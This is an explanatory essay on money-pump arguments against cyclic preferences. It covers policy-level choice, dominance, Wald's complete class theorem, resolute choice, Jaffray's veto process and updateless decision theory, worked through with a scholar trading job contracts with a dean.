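The scholar has been told the dean's offers in advance, which rarely happens in real trading. Suppose instead that the university has two deans. One swaps A for C for free and then stops. The other offers the same swap, then goes on to offer B and then A−. The scholar knows about both deans but can't tell which one is in the office today.

Accepting everything now has an advantage, because it gets the scholar contract C from the first dean. Refusing everything protects the scholar from the second dean but gives up C. A better policy might treat the two deans differently. Suppose the second dean always has all three contracts on his desk when the scholar comes in, and the first dean has only one.

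| Policy | Dean with one offer | Dean with three offers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | C | A− |
| Refuse everything | A | A |
| Refuse everything if there are three contracts on the desk, otherwise accept | C | A |

The last policy dominates the first. It does equally well with one dean and saves the scholar's money with the other.

The same repair works in general. An agent's history at a node is everything it has seen and done up to that point. Any policy that can be pumped can be changed to refuse every offer after histories that occur only in the pump, and to keep its old answers everywhere else. If there is no pump, the agent never meets those histories, so the old and new policies give the same answers and reach the same ending. If there is a pump, the new policy starts refusing as soon as the agent can tell that it is in one. If the agent still has what it started with at that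 point, it keeps it without paying.

This argument doesn't depend on how likely the pump is. The altered policy is better even if only one dean in a million makes all three offers, because the scholar does no worse with the other deans. But the argument does require that the agent can recognize the pump before it has given anything up, and that the offers it gets don't depend on its policy.

If both deans had only one contract on the desk, the scholar would not recognize the second dean until he offered B. By then the scholar would have swapped A for C. They could stop there and keep C, which this scholar prefers to A−. But C is a different job from A−, with a different salary, so stopping doesn't dominate carrying on in the stricter sense. Accepting every trade would then sometimes get the scholar pumped, even though no available policy strictly dominates it.

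### A risk worth taking

An example involving only money avoids arguments about how to compare jobs. Suppose a stranger offers someone a trade. With probability 0.9, the trade leads to a gain of $5. With probability 0.1, the stranger is an exploiter, and further trades leave the person with what they started with, minus $1. The offer looks the same in both cases. Backing out partway through the exploiter's trades would cost more than finishing them.

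On average, accepting is worth

0.9 × $5 − 0.1 × $1 = $4.40

and refusing is worth nothing. The person who accepts will sometimes lose a dollar to an exploiter and get nothing for it. Still, refusing doesn't dominate accepting, because it gives up $5 whenever the stranger is honest. Accepting remains better on average as long as the probability of meeting an exploiter is below five in six.

Even though the person knows all the probabilities, Gustafsson's rule against paying for what one could have kept doesn't forbid accepting here, because a 90% chance of gaining $5 is not a souring of gaining nothing. The person has taken a good risk and been unlucky, like a shopkeeper who accepts banknotes and occasionally gets a forged one.

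Now suppose that exploiters always write their offers in green ink and honest traders never do. The person can refuse green offers and accept the rest, which is worth 0.9 × $5, or $4.50. That is only ten cents better on average than accepting everything, but it does equally well with honest traders and better with exploiters. Accepting everything is now dominated because the person can recognize the pump in time, even though the probabilities and the sums of money are the same as before.

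### A reward for being exploitable

The other condition fails if someone rewards the agent for having a bad policy. Suppose a predictor works out whether the agent would accept a series of trades that would leave the agent $1 poorer. The predictor pays the agent $10 if it would accept them and nothing otherwise. The agent then chooses whether to make the trades.

If the predictor is always right, an agent that accepts the trades ends up $9 richer, and an agent that refuses them gets nothing. So the agent that can be pumped does better overall, even though refusing dominates accepting when we consider only the trades.

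It might seem that dominance should still favor refusing, because one can treat the predictor's payment as a circumstance:

| Policy | Predictor has paid $10 | Predictor has paid nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the trades | +$9 | −$1 |
| Refuse the trades | +$10 | $0 |

Refusing is a dollar better in each column. But if the predictor is always right, an agent that refuses is never in the first column. Comparing policies column by column makes sense only if the agent's policy has no bearing on which column it is in. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, handles the same problem by considering only what he calls simple bets, where the agent treats what it is betting on as independent of whether it accepts. Most people can make a simple bet on the World Series, but a player about to play in it may not be able to.

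How serious the problem is depends on the order of events. If the agent settles on its policy first and the predictor then reads it, the policy causes the payment, so treating the payment as already fixed is a mistake. If the predictor decides before the agent chooses, decision theorists disagree. Some argue that the $10 is already either there or not, so the agent might as well refuse and save a dollar. Others reply that agents who reason this way don't get paid.

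The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate for accepting to be the better policy. If it is right with probability *q* about either kind of agent, accepting is worth $10*q* − $1 on average and refusing is worth $10(1 − *q*), so accepting is better whenever *q* is above 0.55.

The dean makes the same offers to everyone with an A contract and pays nobody for being gullible. He is therefore not a predictor of this kind, and the proof applies to him without these complications.

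### Passing up a sure gain

These two examples show that a policy can lose money to an exploiter without being dominated. A policy can also be dominated even though nobody can take anything from the agent that follows it.

In Elga's main example, a person is offered two bets, one right after the other. The person knows both are coming, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about the weather in between. The first bet loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

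| Policy | Rain | No rain | Best on average if the chance of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only the first bet | −$10 | +$15 | 40% or less |
| Accept both | +$5 | +$5 | 40% to 60% |
| Accept only the second bet | +$15 | −$10 | 60% or more |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 | Never |

Accepting both bets dominates refusing both, because it gains $5 whatever the weather. But a person who refuses both bets only passes up a gain and loses nothing, like Rabinowicz's agent who refused to start trading toward A+ and kept A.

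Elga thinks that any perfectly rational person would accept at least one of the bets. A person who gives rain an exact probability always will, because the first bet is worth taking on its own if that probability is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%. Elga is arguing against the view that a rational person's probability can be a range, such as 10% to 80%. It is natural to say that each bet is optional for someone with such a range, and that they are therefore allowed to refuse both.

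Isaac Levi, who defended such ranges, accepted that consequence. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue instead that Elga assumes too much about how rational people must handle sequences of choices, and that someone with imprecise probabilities can still choose reasonably.

Whether passing up $5 counts as losing $5 depends on what the person started with. Suppose they already hold both bets, which together guarantee $5, and a stranger offers to take each one for free. If they regard each bet as optional, they may give away both, one after the other, and end up $5 worse off than if they had refused. A person who always sticks with what they have would avoid this loss, but would also miss the $5 if they started without the bets.

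Gustafsson wants money-pump arguments to rely only on losses of the kind the stranger inflicts, because in some endless series of offers even people with faultless preferences have to pass up a sure gain. If passing it up counted as irrational, the argument would rule out faultless preferences too. This restriction makes the argument safer, but it also makes avoiding pumps a rather low standard, since someone who refuses every trade meets it.

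### How much consistency does safety require?

In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden formally defined invulnerability to money pumps and considered agents who also meet a second requirement, which they called maximal opportunism. As its name suggests, this requirement is about making the most of opportunities, so the person who refuses every trade can't expect to satisfy it.

Cubitt and Sugden proved that behavior can meet both requirements and still violate every standard consistency assumption, so the two requirements together don't force an agent to have orderly preferences.

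They also found two further conditions that, when combined with maximal opportunism, ensure that the agent's choices fit a single ranking of the options and satisfy the sure-thing principle. According to this principle, a choice between two gambles should ignore any circumstances in which both give the same result.

Given this result, the wish not to lose money isn't enough on its own to derive consistent preferences. The derivation also needs the extra conditions, which require their own defense. Gustafsson's argument needs extra premises too, including backward induction and separability.

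### Wald's complete class theorem

In the table of weather bets, refusing both bets is the only dominated policy, and it is also the only one that is never best, whatever the chance of rain. The statistician Abraham Wald proved that a similar link between being dominated and never being best holds much more generally.

Wald studied procedures for making decisions from data. A procedure gives an action for every observation the statistician might make, so it is a policy in a short tree. Its risk, written *r*(θ, δ), is the average loss from following procedure δ when the true state of the world is θ. One procedure dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A procedure is admissible if no other procedure dominates it.

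A Bayes procedure is one that does best on average for some assignment of probabilities to the states. If π(θ) is the probability of state θ, it minimizes the sum

Σ π(θ) *r*(θ, δ)

over all the available procedures. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed that under some weak conditions, for any procedure that isn't Bayes there is a Bayes procedure whose risk is no higher in any state. Someone who wants low risk can therefore choose among the Bayes procedures and ignore the rest.

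Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, set out the neatest case, in which there are finitely many states and every loss is finite. The connection then runs in both directions:

- Every admissible procedure is Bayes for some probabilities.
- Every procedure that is Bayes for probabilities that give each state a positive chance is admissible.

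The second claim is easier to see. If another procedure did at least as well in every state and better in one, it would also do better on average, as long as that state had some chance of occurring. If that state had no chance of occurring, the difference would not affect the average. For example, someone certain of rain could be indifferent between two policies that differ only in what they lose when it is dry.

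When there are two states, a graph shows why the first claim is true. Plot each weather policy as a point, with its payoff in rain on the horizontal axis and its payoff without rain on the vertical axis. The person can also toss a coin to choose between policies, which adds the points on the straight lines between them and in the area these lines enclose. A policy is admissible if every point in this area that pays more in one state pays less in the other. You can draw a straight line through any admissible policy's point so that the whole area is on one side of the line. The slope of the line corresponds to a chance of rain, and for that chance of rain no policy has a higher average payoff.

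The theorem holds only if policies can include coin tosses. Suppose one policy pays $10 only if it rains, another pays $10 only if it doesn't, and a third pays $4 either way. Neither of the first two dominates the third, but the third is never best on average, because whatever the chance of rain, one of the others is worth at least $5. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two pays $5 on average whether or not it rains, so it dominates the third. A cautious person might reasonably prefer the certain $4, so applying the theorem to them requires replacing the dollar amounts with numbers that reflect their attitude to risk.

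The connection also fails when there are infinitely many states. Duanmu and Roy explain that if the unknown state can be any point in ordinary space, some admissible procedures are not Bayes for any probabilities. Statisticians have restored the connection by adding technical conditions or by allowing "probabilities" that don't add up to one. Duanmu and Roy restore it by using infinitely small numbers.

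With infinitely many actions, there may be no admissible procedure. In one of their examples, the statistician picks a number greater than 0 and no greater than 1, and the loss is the number picked. Whatever number the statistician picks, half that number would have given a smaller loss. Every policy in that problem is dominated, so we can't criticize anyone just for following a dominated one.

Wald's theorem starts with a number for the loss from each action in each state. To have such numbers, an agent must already be able to rank all the possible results, and averages of the numbers must already measure how good or bad a gamble is. The theorem adds probabilities for the states. Because it assumes the ranking, it can't be used to argue that an agent must have one, so it doesn't prove that anyone who avoids dominated policies must be maximizing expected utility, which is the average value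 of the results weighted by their probabilities.

For a person who cares only about money, the assumption is harmless, which is why the theorem has something to offer against refusing both of Elga's bets. It has nothing to offer against the scholar's cycle. If *u* were a measure of how much the scholar values each contract, it would have to satisfy

*u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A)

and no numbers do. The scholar can still avoid every dominated policy in the dean's office by refusing all three offers, or by stopping at C or B. Nothing in Wald's theorem requires them to give up any of their three preferences first.

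## How does choosing a policy once remove the losing sequence?

A scholar who chooses at the policy level does all their comparing before the dean makes his first offer. They follow five steps:

1. List every policy the tree allows.
2. Work out the prospect of each one, meaning the endings it could lead to and how likely each ending is.
3. Discard every dominated policy.
4. Pick one of the policies that remain.
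5. Carry it out, giving its answer at every node.

The dean can't pump a scholar who follows these steps, as long as the tree is finite, the scholar knows all of it, and refusing every offer is an available policy. The proof is short:

- A finite tree has finitely many nodes and answers, so the scholar can finish the list.
- A pumped policy leads to a souring of what the scholar would get by refusing everything. Refusing everything therefore dominates it, and step 3 removes it.
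- Step 3 can't remove every policy. Whenever it removes one, another policy on the list is better in some respect and worse in none. If step 3 removes that one too, a third is better still. These improvements never lead back to an earlier policy, so on a finite list they must end at a policy that nothing dominates.
- The scholar carries out one of the remaining policies, and none of those is a pumped policy.

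The third point holds only for dominance in the stricter sense, since a cycle can leave every policy dominated in the looser one.

Chance events make step 2 important. In Gustafsson's pump with the random draw, whatever the result of the draw, refusing at first and then paying $40 to swap isn't clearly worse than refusing everything, because it ends in a different job. But the overall prospect of that plan is a souring of the free draw, so in step 3 the scholar has to compare whole prospects as well as the results of each draw.

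### The four policies in the upfront pump

In the upfront pump, where the dean asks for $20 before offering B and then C, the scholar can behave in four ways:

| Policy | Ends with | Endings the scholar likes less | Endings the scholar likes more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once | A− | B | A, C |
| Refuse once, then take B | B | C | A, A− |
| Refuse twice, then take C | C | A, A− | B |
| Refuse everything | A | A−, B | C |

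Step 3 removes the policy of paying at once, because refusing everything leads to the same job with $20 more. The other three policies lead to different jobs at different salaries, so none of them dominates another.

The policy-level scholar counts refusing every trade as an option, so they compare A− directly with A. A sophisticated scholar rules that option out because they expect to swap A for C at node 3.

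Step 4 is harder because the scholar's preferences form a cycle, so there is no best policy to choose. For each ending in the table, there is another the scholar likes more, and removing A− doesn't change that.

Gustafsson's alternative is the Uncovered-Choice Rule. One prospect covers another if the agent prefers it to that prospect and also to everything the agent likes less than that prospect. The rule permits any prospect that no available prospect covers. Here is how it applies to the table:

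- A covers A−, because the scholar prefers A to A− and also to B, the only ending they like less than A−.
- C doesn't cover A, because the scholar prefers A to B but doesn't prefer C to B.
- Neither A nor A− covers B, because the scholar prefers B to C but doesn't prefer A or A− to C.
- B doesn't cover C, because the scholar prefers C to A but doesn't prefer B to A.

The rule therefore permits A, B and C and excludes A−, even if the scholar skips step 3. But the exclusion of A− depends on how the scholar ranks it against C. Gustafsson assumes, plausibly, that someone who prefers C to A also prefers C to A−. If the scholar instead preferred A− to C, A would no longer cover A−, and the rule would permit paying. Discarding dominated policies first avoids this problem, because it removes A− before the scholar applies the rule.

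The scholar must also apply the rule only once, because a naive scholar who applies it again partway through the standard pump can end up paying.

### What the surviving policies cost

The rule leaves three policies and gives no reason to choose one over the others, so the scholar might as well draw lots. Whichever they pick, they will have to make one choice that they would not make if they were deciding trade by trade:

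| Policy | Node | What the scholar turns down | What they get instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with B | 1 | Full professorship at $5,000, less $20 | Associate professorship at $5,500 |
| End with C | 2 | Associate professorship at $5,500 | Assistant professorship at $6,000 |
| End with A | 3 | Assistant professorship at $6,000 | Full professorship at $5,000 |

In each row, the scholar turns down the option they prefer. Paying at once is the only policy that never requires this, at least for a scholar who correctly predicts that refusing would lead to B.

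Some of the three policies take more resolve to follow than others. To end with B, the scholar has to go against their preference only at the start. After that, they would take B anyway, and Ahmed's self-regulating scholar also ends up with B. To keep A, the scholar has to reach the last offer and turn down a job they prefer, when they have nothing further to gain by refusing. Philosophers disagree about whether that refusal is rational.

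The procedure prevents the loss without changing the scholar's preferences, so a scholar who keeps the full professorship would still rather be an assistant professor on $6,000. The dean can still make money from the scholar. In the original story he charges $20 for every trade, so the four possible endings are A, C less $20, B less $40, and A less $60. Step 3 removes only the last of these, and the Uncovered-Choice Rule permits the other three. The scholar may therefore choose to pay $40 to move from a full professorship to an associate one, which they like less. Few people would call that a good deal, but it isn't a pump, because the scholar ends up with a different job.

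### Choosing strategies and choosing moves

Game theorists distinguish the extensive form of a problem, the full tree, from its normal form, a list of whole strategies to choose from at once. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that this difference shouldn't matter. As Edward McClennen explains in *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, Hammond started from the principle that people should value acts by their consequences. If two trees offer the same consequences, a person should therefore reach the same ones in both, whatever their structure.

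Hammond also required people to behave the same way in part of a tree as they would if that part were the whole problem, which is a form of separability. He applied his requirements to all finite trees, and still does in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022).

The scholar can't meet both requirements. Suppose the dean offers all three contracts for free, but in one of three different orders:

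| First choice | Choice after going on | What the scholar takes there | Ending this rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take B or go on | A or C | C | A |
| Take C or go on | A or B | A | B |
| Take A or go on | B or C | B | C |

All three trees have the same endings, so the scholar should reach the same ending in each. But the first tree rules out A, the second rules out B, and the third rules out C, so no ending is left to choose.

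Hammond kept both requirements and concluded that rational preferences must be orderly. An agent who keeps cyclic preferences has to give up one of the requirements. Agents who choose trade by trade give up the requirement that the structure of the tree not affect the result. For example, the standard pump and the upfront pump have the same four endings, but a sophisticated scholar finishes with C in one and A− in the other. Agents who choose a policy can reach the same ending in both trees, but they have to give up separability.

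### McClennen's resolute choice

McClennen gave up separability too. His resolute chooser adopts a plan at the start and follows it, even at nodes where they would choose differently if they had arrived without the plan.

He argued for this partly by showing that sophisticated choosers can lose money through their caution. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), another chapter of the same book, he describes situations where an entrepreneur can charge a sophisticated agent a modest fee for a service the agent could perform for free. The agent would do better without the entrepreneur however events turned out, but pays because they don't trust their later self to follow the plan. The scholar who pays the dean $20 at node 1 has the same problem.

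Critics replied that the comparison is unfair because the better plan isn't feasible. They argued that people can make resolutions but can't carry them out, and that anyone who tries to be resolute will end up choosing myopically. If they are right, step 5 of the procedure fails, and the proof no longer shows that the scholar avoids the losing sequence.

### Updateless decision theory

People interested in artificial intelligence later developed a similar idea. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced a puzzle called counterfactual mugging in March 2009, and that August Wei Dai published a proposal on the online forum LessWrong that could handle it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai asks how an AI should choose its output when its input contains all its memories and everything it senses.

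In Dai's version of the puzzle, an agent has $100 and a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse when asked | $100 | $100 | $100 |

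An agent who decides after seeing heads compares having nothing with having $100, and refuses to pay. Dai's agent pays the $100. After seeing heads, it still considers the tails case, because its output also affects what Omega does on tails.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes the best agent as the one with the best policy, or mapping from observations to actions, as judged by the beliefs it started with. Dai's first version of the theory instead chose the best output for the input it had received, without comparing policies. *UDT1.01* likens this to a player acting independently of what everyone else is deciding.

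Suppose two copies of an agent wake up in rooms numbered 1 and 2 and win a prize only if they give different answers. A copy that considers only its own answer has no reason to prefer yes or no. An agent that compares mappings from room number to answer can choose "yes in room 1, no in room 2", and both copies can follow it.

Dai made this change in February 2010. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a mapping *f* as

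EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*)

where *E* is a possible history of the world, *M*(*f*, *E*) is how likely the agent thinks that history is if it implements *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values it. The sum covers all the histories. Before looking at its input, the agent finds the mapping with the highest total. It then looks up what that mapping says to do.

Updateless decision theory shares the first two steps of the policy-level procedure, but it can't complete the procedure for the scholar. Its formula needs a number *U* for every history, and no set of numbers fits the scholar's cyclic preferences. An agent whose preferences do fit such numbers doesn't need protection from the dean.

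The updateless agent and the resolute agent also depart from ordinary choice for different reasons. McClennen's resolute agent keeps to an earlier plan even when it now prefers something else. The updateless agent judges policies by its original beliefs, even after it has learned more. It doesn't need an earlier plan, because it can work out later which policy would have been best and follow it. In the dean's office there is nothing to learn between offers, so this difference disappears. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* brings the two ideas closer by treating the updateless agent's behavior as cooperation with its past self.

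### Too many policies to list

Listing every policy is easy in the dean's office, where there are only four. But suppose there are four rounds, and in each the dean tosses a coin and then makes an offer that depends on all the tosses and answers so far. The scholar might then have to answer at any of 170 nodes, and has more than a billion different policies to choose from.

Backward induction needs only one decision at each of the 170 nodes. It is called dynamic programming when used to compute the best policy, and it works by discarding inferior options as it goes. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) states a condition under which this is safe, called monotonicity: if one prospect is at least as good as another, combining each with the same third prospect must not reverse the order. Expected utility meets this condition, but many other ways of ranking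 prospects don't.

Jean-Yves Jaffray, a decision theorist, illustrated the failure with a small decision tree. This similar example uses invented amounts. A sealed envelope contains a red or a blue card, and a player has no idea which. If the player enters the game, blue pays $20, and red lets them choose between $5 and a second envelope containing either $12 or nothing. If they decline, they get $19 for blue and $4 for red. The player ranks options by adding the highest and lowest amounts they might get, which Jaffray thinks is defensible for someone in complete ignorance.

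| Policy | Red | Blue | Highest plus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter, and take the $5 on red | $5 | $20 | 25 |
| Enter, and open the second envelope on red | $12 or $0 | $20 | 20 |
| Decline | $4 | $19 | 23 |

At the start, the best policy is to enter and take the $5. But once the player sees a red card, the second envelope scores 12 and the $5 only 10, so dynamic programming rules out taking the $5. Entering is then worth 20 and declining is worth 23, so the player declines and gets a dollar less than the best policy would have paid, whichever card is in the envelope.

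The player's best choice after a red card depends on what a blue card would have paid. If blue paid only $6 for entering and $5 for declining, opening the second envelope would be part of the best policy. An algorithm that solves the red branch by itself can't take the blue payoffs into account.

### Jaffray's conference of selves

McClennen described an agent's resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, turned this description into a method of calculation. For Jaffray, a future self is the part of a person's present mind that looks after their interests at a later node. These selves can't hide their intentions from one another, so he thinks they should cooperate more easily than separate players in a game.

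The selves' common goal is to avoid a dominated policy. Each is willing to accept something worse than its best option, but only up to a fixed limit. The method, which Jaffray calls the simple veto process, works like this:

1. Generate some policies that nothing dominates. One way is to assign a positive probability to every state and find the policy with the highest average payoff. Dynamic programming works for this, and different probabilities can give different policies.
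2. Remove from the tree every move that belongs to none of these policies.
3. Start with the last decisions. At each node, find the most valuable way of continuing that any remaining policy offers, and veto every policy whose continuation falls short of it by more than the limit.
4. Move back to the previous decisions and repeat, ignoring policies that a later self has vetoed.
5. At the first node, choose the best policy left.

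In the card game, the first two steps remove declining. The self who sees a red card would give up 2 points by taking the $5. If its limit is at least 2, it allows that policy, and the first self chooses it. If its limit is 1, it vetoes the policy, and the player enters and opens the second envelope. Either way, the player avoids the dominated policy.

In larger trees, the method can fail because different selves veto different policies until none is left. Jaffray suggests generating more policies at the start. He also describes a faster version, the strong veto process, which keeps at most one continuation for each possible move at a node and so vetoes more policies.

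The scholar can't use either version directly, because a limit on how much value to give up requires a measure of value. Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* describes a weaker arrangement, justifiable choice, that suits them better. Each self promises only that its moves will each belong to at least one undominated policy. The person then uses backward induction on the remaining tree.

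In the upfront pump, this promise rules out paying at node 1, so the scholar refuses and then takes B. In the standard pump, it rules out the final trade for A−. The scholar now foresees that trading would leave them with B, so they refuse the first offer and keep A. A very small promise therefore prevents the loss in both trees. In trees with chance events, however, the promise doesn't always prevent a dominated policy, because moves that each belong to some good policy can combine into a bad one.

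### Remembering what one gave up

The simpler-sounding defense of never completing a pump requires the scholar to remember which contract they started with. Suppose they hold contract B and the dean offers A for $20. Accepting would complete a pump if they started with A, but it would be an ordinary purchase of a job they like more if they started with B. The contract, the offer and the price are the same in both cases, so the scholar can't tell which answer to give without remembering. *McClennen on Resolute Choice* makes the same point about plans in general, that people can't coordinate a present choice with an earlier one unless they can remember it.

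Some policies need very little memory. To refuse everything, the scholar only has to keep saying no. To stop at C in the standard pump, they can check which contract they hold, then trade if it is A and refuse if it is C.

To follow the general rule, the scholar needs a record of every contract they have held and how much money they had at the time. They can then refuse any trade that would return them to one of those contracts with less money than they had before. Even if they know nothing about future offers, this prevents any series of trades from leaving them in an earlier position with less money.

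But the rule may stop the scholar too late. When the dean charges for every trade, the scholar pays $20 for C and $20 for B, and then refuses to buy back A. They finish as an associate professor with $40 less, although they would rather have completed the pump and been a full professor with $60 less.

### Offers the policy didn't cover

The proof at the start assumed that the scholar knew the whole tree. Suppose instead that the dean announces only one offer, a free swap of A for C. The scholar lists two policies, picks the one that ends with C, and carries it out. The dean then unexpectedly offers B.

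The scholar's policy doesn't cover this offer. If they run the procedure again, they have two new policies to choose from, keeping C or taking B, and they take B. When the dean surprises them again by offering A−, they compare it with B and pay. They chose a whole policy each time, and no policy in any of the three small trees was dominated, but they still paid to get back the job they started with, just as a myopic chooser would have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the computer owner Alex could keep losing money this way as long as unexpected offers keep appearing.

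Even if surprise explains the loss, the scholar has still lost the money. A standing instruction to refuse any offer the dean hadn't announced would have protected them, but it would also require them to turn down a full professorship at $7,000. The record of past contracts is less restrictive, since it would let them accept the better salary and still refuse A−.

Updateless decision theory avoids the gap in principle, because its mapping covers every possible input. The discussion below Dai's post describes a giant lookup table where an AI's creator has written the best output for every input the AI might encounter. But even for inputs only 100 bits long, the table would need about 10³⁰ rows. To fill them in, the creator would also have to judge in advance how likely each series of offers was.

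## Why would an agent keep to its policy when the last trade looks better?

Suppose the scholar enters the upfront pump with a policy of refusing everything. They refuse to pay the dean $20, refuse the associate professorship, and reach node 3. The dean now offers to swap the full professorship at $5,000 for the assistant professorship at $6,000. The policy requires the scholar to refuse, but they still prefer the assistant professorship (C) to the full professorship (A), and the dean has no more offers. They keep the $20 whatever they answer, so refusing would only leave them with the job they like less.

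Gustafsson finds six accounts in the literature of how a resolute agent could get past a node like this. In one of them, the agent keeps to a plan only as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate, which doesn't help a scholar who prefers C. In the other five, the scholar refuses:

| Gustafsson's name for the account | Why the scholar refuses C |
|---|---|
| Counter-Preferential | They prefer C but refuse it anyway |
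| Revision | Adopting the policy made them prefer A to C |
| Constraint | Adopting the policy made them unable to accept C |
| Second-Order | They prefer C, but they also have a preference for being steadfast |
| Fine-Grained | They prefer "A, having kept to the plan" to "C, having abandoned it" |

McClennen, who introduced resolute choice, never settled on one of these. In his 1990 book, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences. By 1997 he thought the right account would probably combine this with the Constraint and Second-Order ideas, but he admitted, "I have not yet worked out an account that I find fully satisfactory" (quoted in Rabinowicz).

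### Refusing what one prefers

People sometimes act against what they currently think best, and others admire them for it. Someone who has given up smoking may decide at a party that one last cigarette would be a good idea, and still not smoke it. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) discusses this kind of case and Richard Holton's explanation that a resolution gives a person reasons not to reconsider. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, treat resolve as a rational capacity in its own right. On their view, people can be weak-willed even when they aren't acting against their better judgment.

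Gustafsson objects that the scholar's preference for C is supposed to take account of everything they care about. If they still prefer C after considering rank, salary, pride and respect for their own past decisions, they have no reason left to keep A.

The example of the smoker doesn't help much here, because the smoker's judgment has changed. Yesterday they thought smoking would be a mistake, and tomorrow they will probably think so again. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* bases its solution on this change, arguing that people can rationally stay resolute by paying attention to their disagreement with their past judgments. But the scholar at node 3 doesn't disagree with their past judgment, because they already preferred C to A when the dean announced his offers.

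Holton's explanation is a little better, because the scholar could refuse C without comparing it with A again. But they made that comparison before adopting the policy, and they can remember the result without reconsidering anything.

### Doing better by one's own lights

Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, also examines arguments that evaluate ways of deliberating instead of each action directly. McClennen (1993) suggests a similar approach in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, where he complains that under standard decision theory people can treat a rule only as a "maxim", and so have to settle for second best.

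Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) develops the argument with a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the neighbor's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together. The neighbor will help first, but only if they expect help in return, and they are good at spotting insincerity. The first farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once the neighbor has helped, the farmer would only lose time by returning the help.

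If the farmer judges each action by its consequences, they know they won't return the help, so they can't sincerely promise to. Both farmers then harvest alone.

Gauthier concludes that the farmer is deliberating in the wrong way. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how well a person's life goes, including the actions it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. A farmer who would return the help does better than one who wouldn't, so it is rational to return it, even though by then doing so only makes him worse off.

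He adds a limit. A person should keep a commitment only if they expect to do better by making and keeping it than they would have done without any commitment. Without a policy, the scholar would pay the dean and end with A−, so the limit gives these results:

| Policy | Ends with | Compared with A− |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | A | Preferred |
| Refuse twice, then take C | C | Preferred |
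| Refuse once, then take B | B | Less preferred |

So a scholar who has adopted the policy of refusing everything should keep A at node 3. Gauthier's limit also excludes the policy of taking B, which the Uncovered-Choice Rule permits. But Gauthier was writing about people who can say which course of action would be best, and the scholar can't. His limit narrows the scholar's list of policies but leaves more than one.

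Gustafsson answers, crediting the philosopher Michael Bratman, that the scholar's reason for adopting the policy no longer applies by node 3. The scholar adopted it because A was better than A−. At node 3, the choice is between A and C, and the scholar prefers C.

Gauthier faces the same objection in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A wealthy man will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The man is very good at reading intentions, and he doesn't care whether you drink it. By morning, you have nothing to gain from drinking. Kavka thought that drinking couldn't be rational, and that a rational person would therefore find it hard to form the intention.

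Gauthier thinks you should drink the toxin and that it is "mad not to be the sort of person who would." Suppose you could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that released the toxin at eight. If this convinced the wealthy man, the million dollars would be worth both the bad night and the illness. But someone who simply makes up their mind to drink gets the same money without the night on the couch.

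The couch example shows that being bound to drink is worthwhile. It doesn't show that someone who is free at eight in the morning has a reason to drink, because the person on the couch has no choice by then. Gauthier evaluates a way of deciding by everything it leads to, while Gustafsson evaluates a single choice by what it can still lead to, so both can be right about what they evaluate. Gauthier also concedes that, because people deliberate at different times, even his account can't guarantee that acting on one's reasons will make one's life go as well as possible.

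### Coming to prefer the policy

On McClennen's original account, the agent faces no conflict at the last node because committing to a plan changes their preferences. Rabinowicz gives the example of an agent who plans to make two trades and refuse the third. At the start, the agent would prefer to make the third trade, but by the time they have made the first two, their commitment has reversed that preference and they are happy to refuse. In the same way, a scholar who adopts the policy of refusing every trade would come to prefer A to C and would have no difficulty refusing at node 3.

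This is realistic enough, since people often become fonder of a choice after committing to it. But a scholar who keeps their money by giving up their cyclic preferences has made the change that the money-pump argument supports. Gustafsson says it would be a bigger problem for the argument if otherwise rational people kept their cyclic preferences and kept paying.

A defender of cyclic preferences could reply that the change might be temporary. The scholar might prefer A to C until the dean has finished, then go back to their old preferences. They would have cyclic preferences most of the time without ever losing money because of them. But they would have to suspend the cycle whenever someone was about to trade with them, which is when preferences between jobs matter most.

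Gustafsson also points out that this account gives the scholar two ways to refuse the first offer. They can refuse and leave their preferences alone, or refuse and adopt a policy that changes them. If both are possible, both should appear in the decision tree, but the original tree has only one.

### Binding oneself

The Constraint account has the same problem. On this account, an agent who has adopted a policy can no longer deviate from it. Some resolute people say they "couldn't possibly" break a resolution, but Gustafsson thinks this misdescribes what planning is like. A scholar who has decided to refuse C can still sign the contract, even if they never will.

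If the scholar really can remove their own later options, doing so is an extra option at node 1. Gustafsson compares this to Odysseus, who could sail past the Sirens either tied to the mast or untied. A decision tree that showed only the untied voyage would leave out the option he took.

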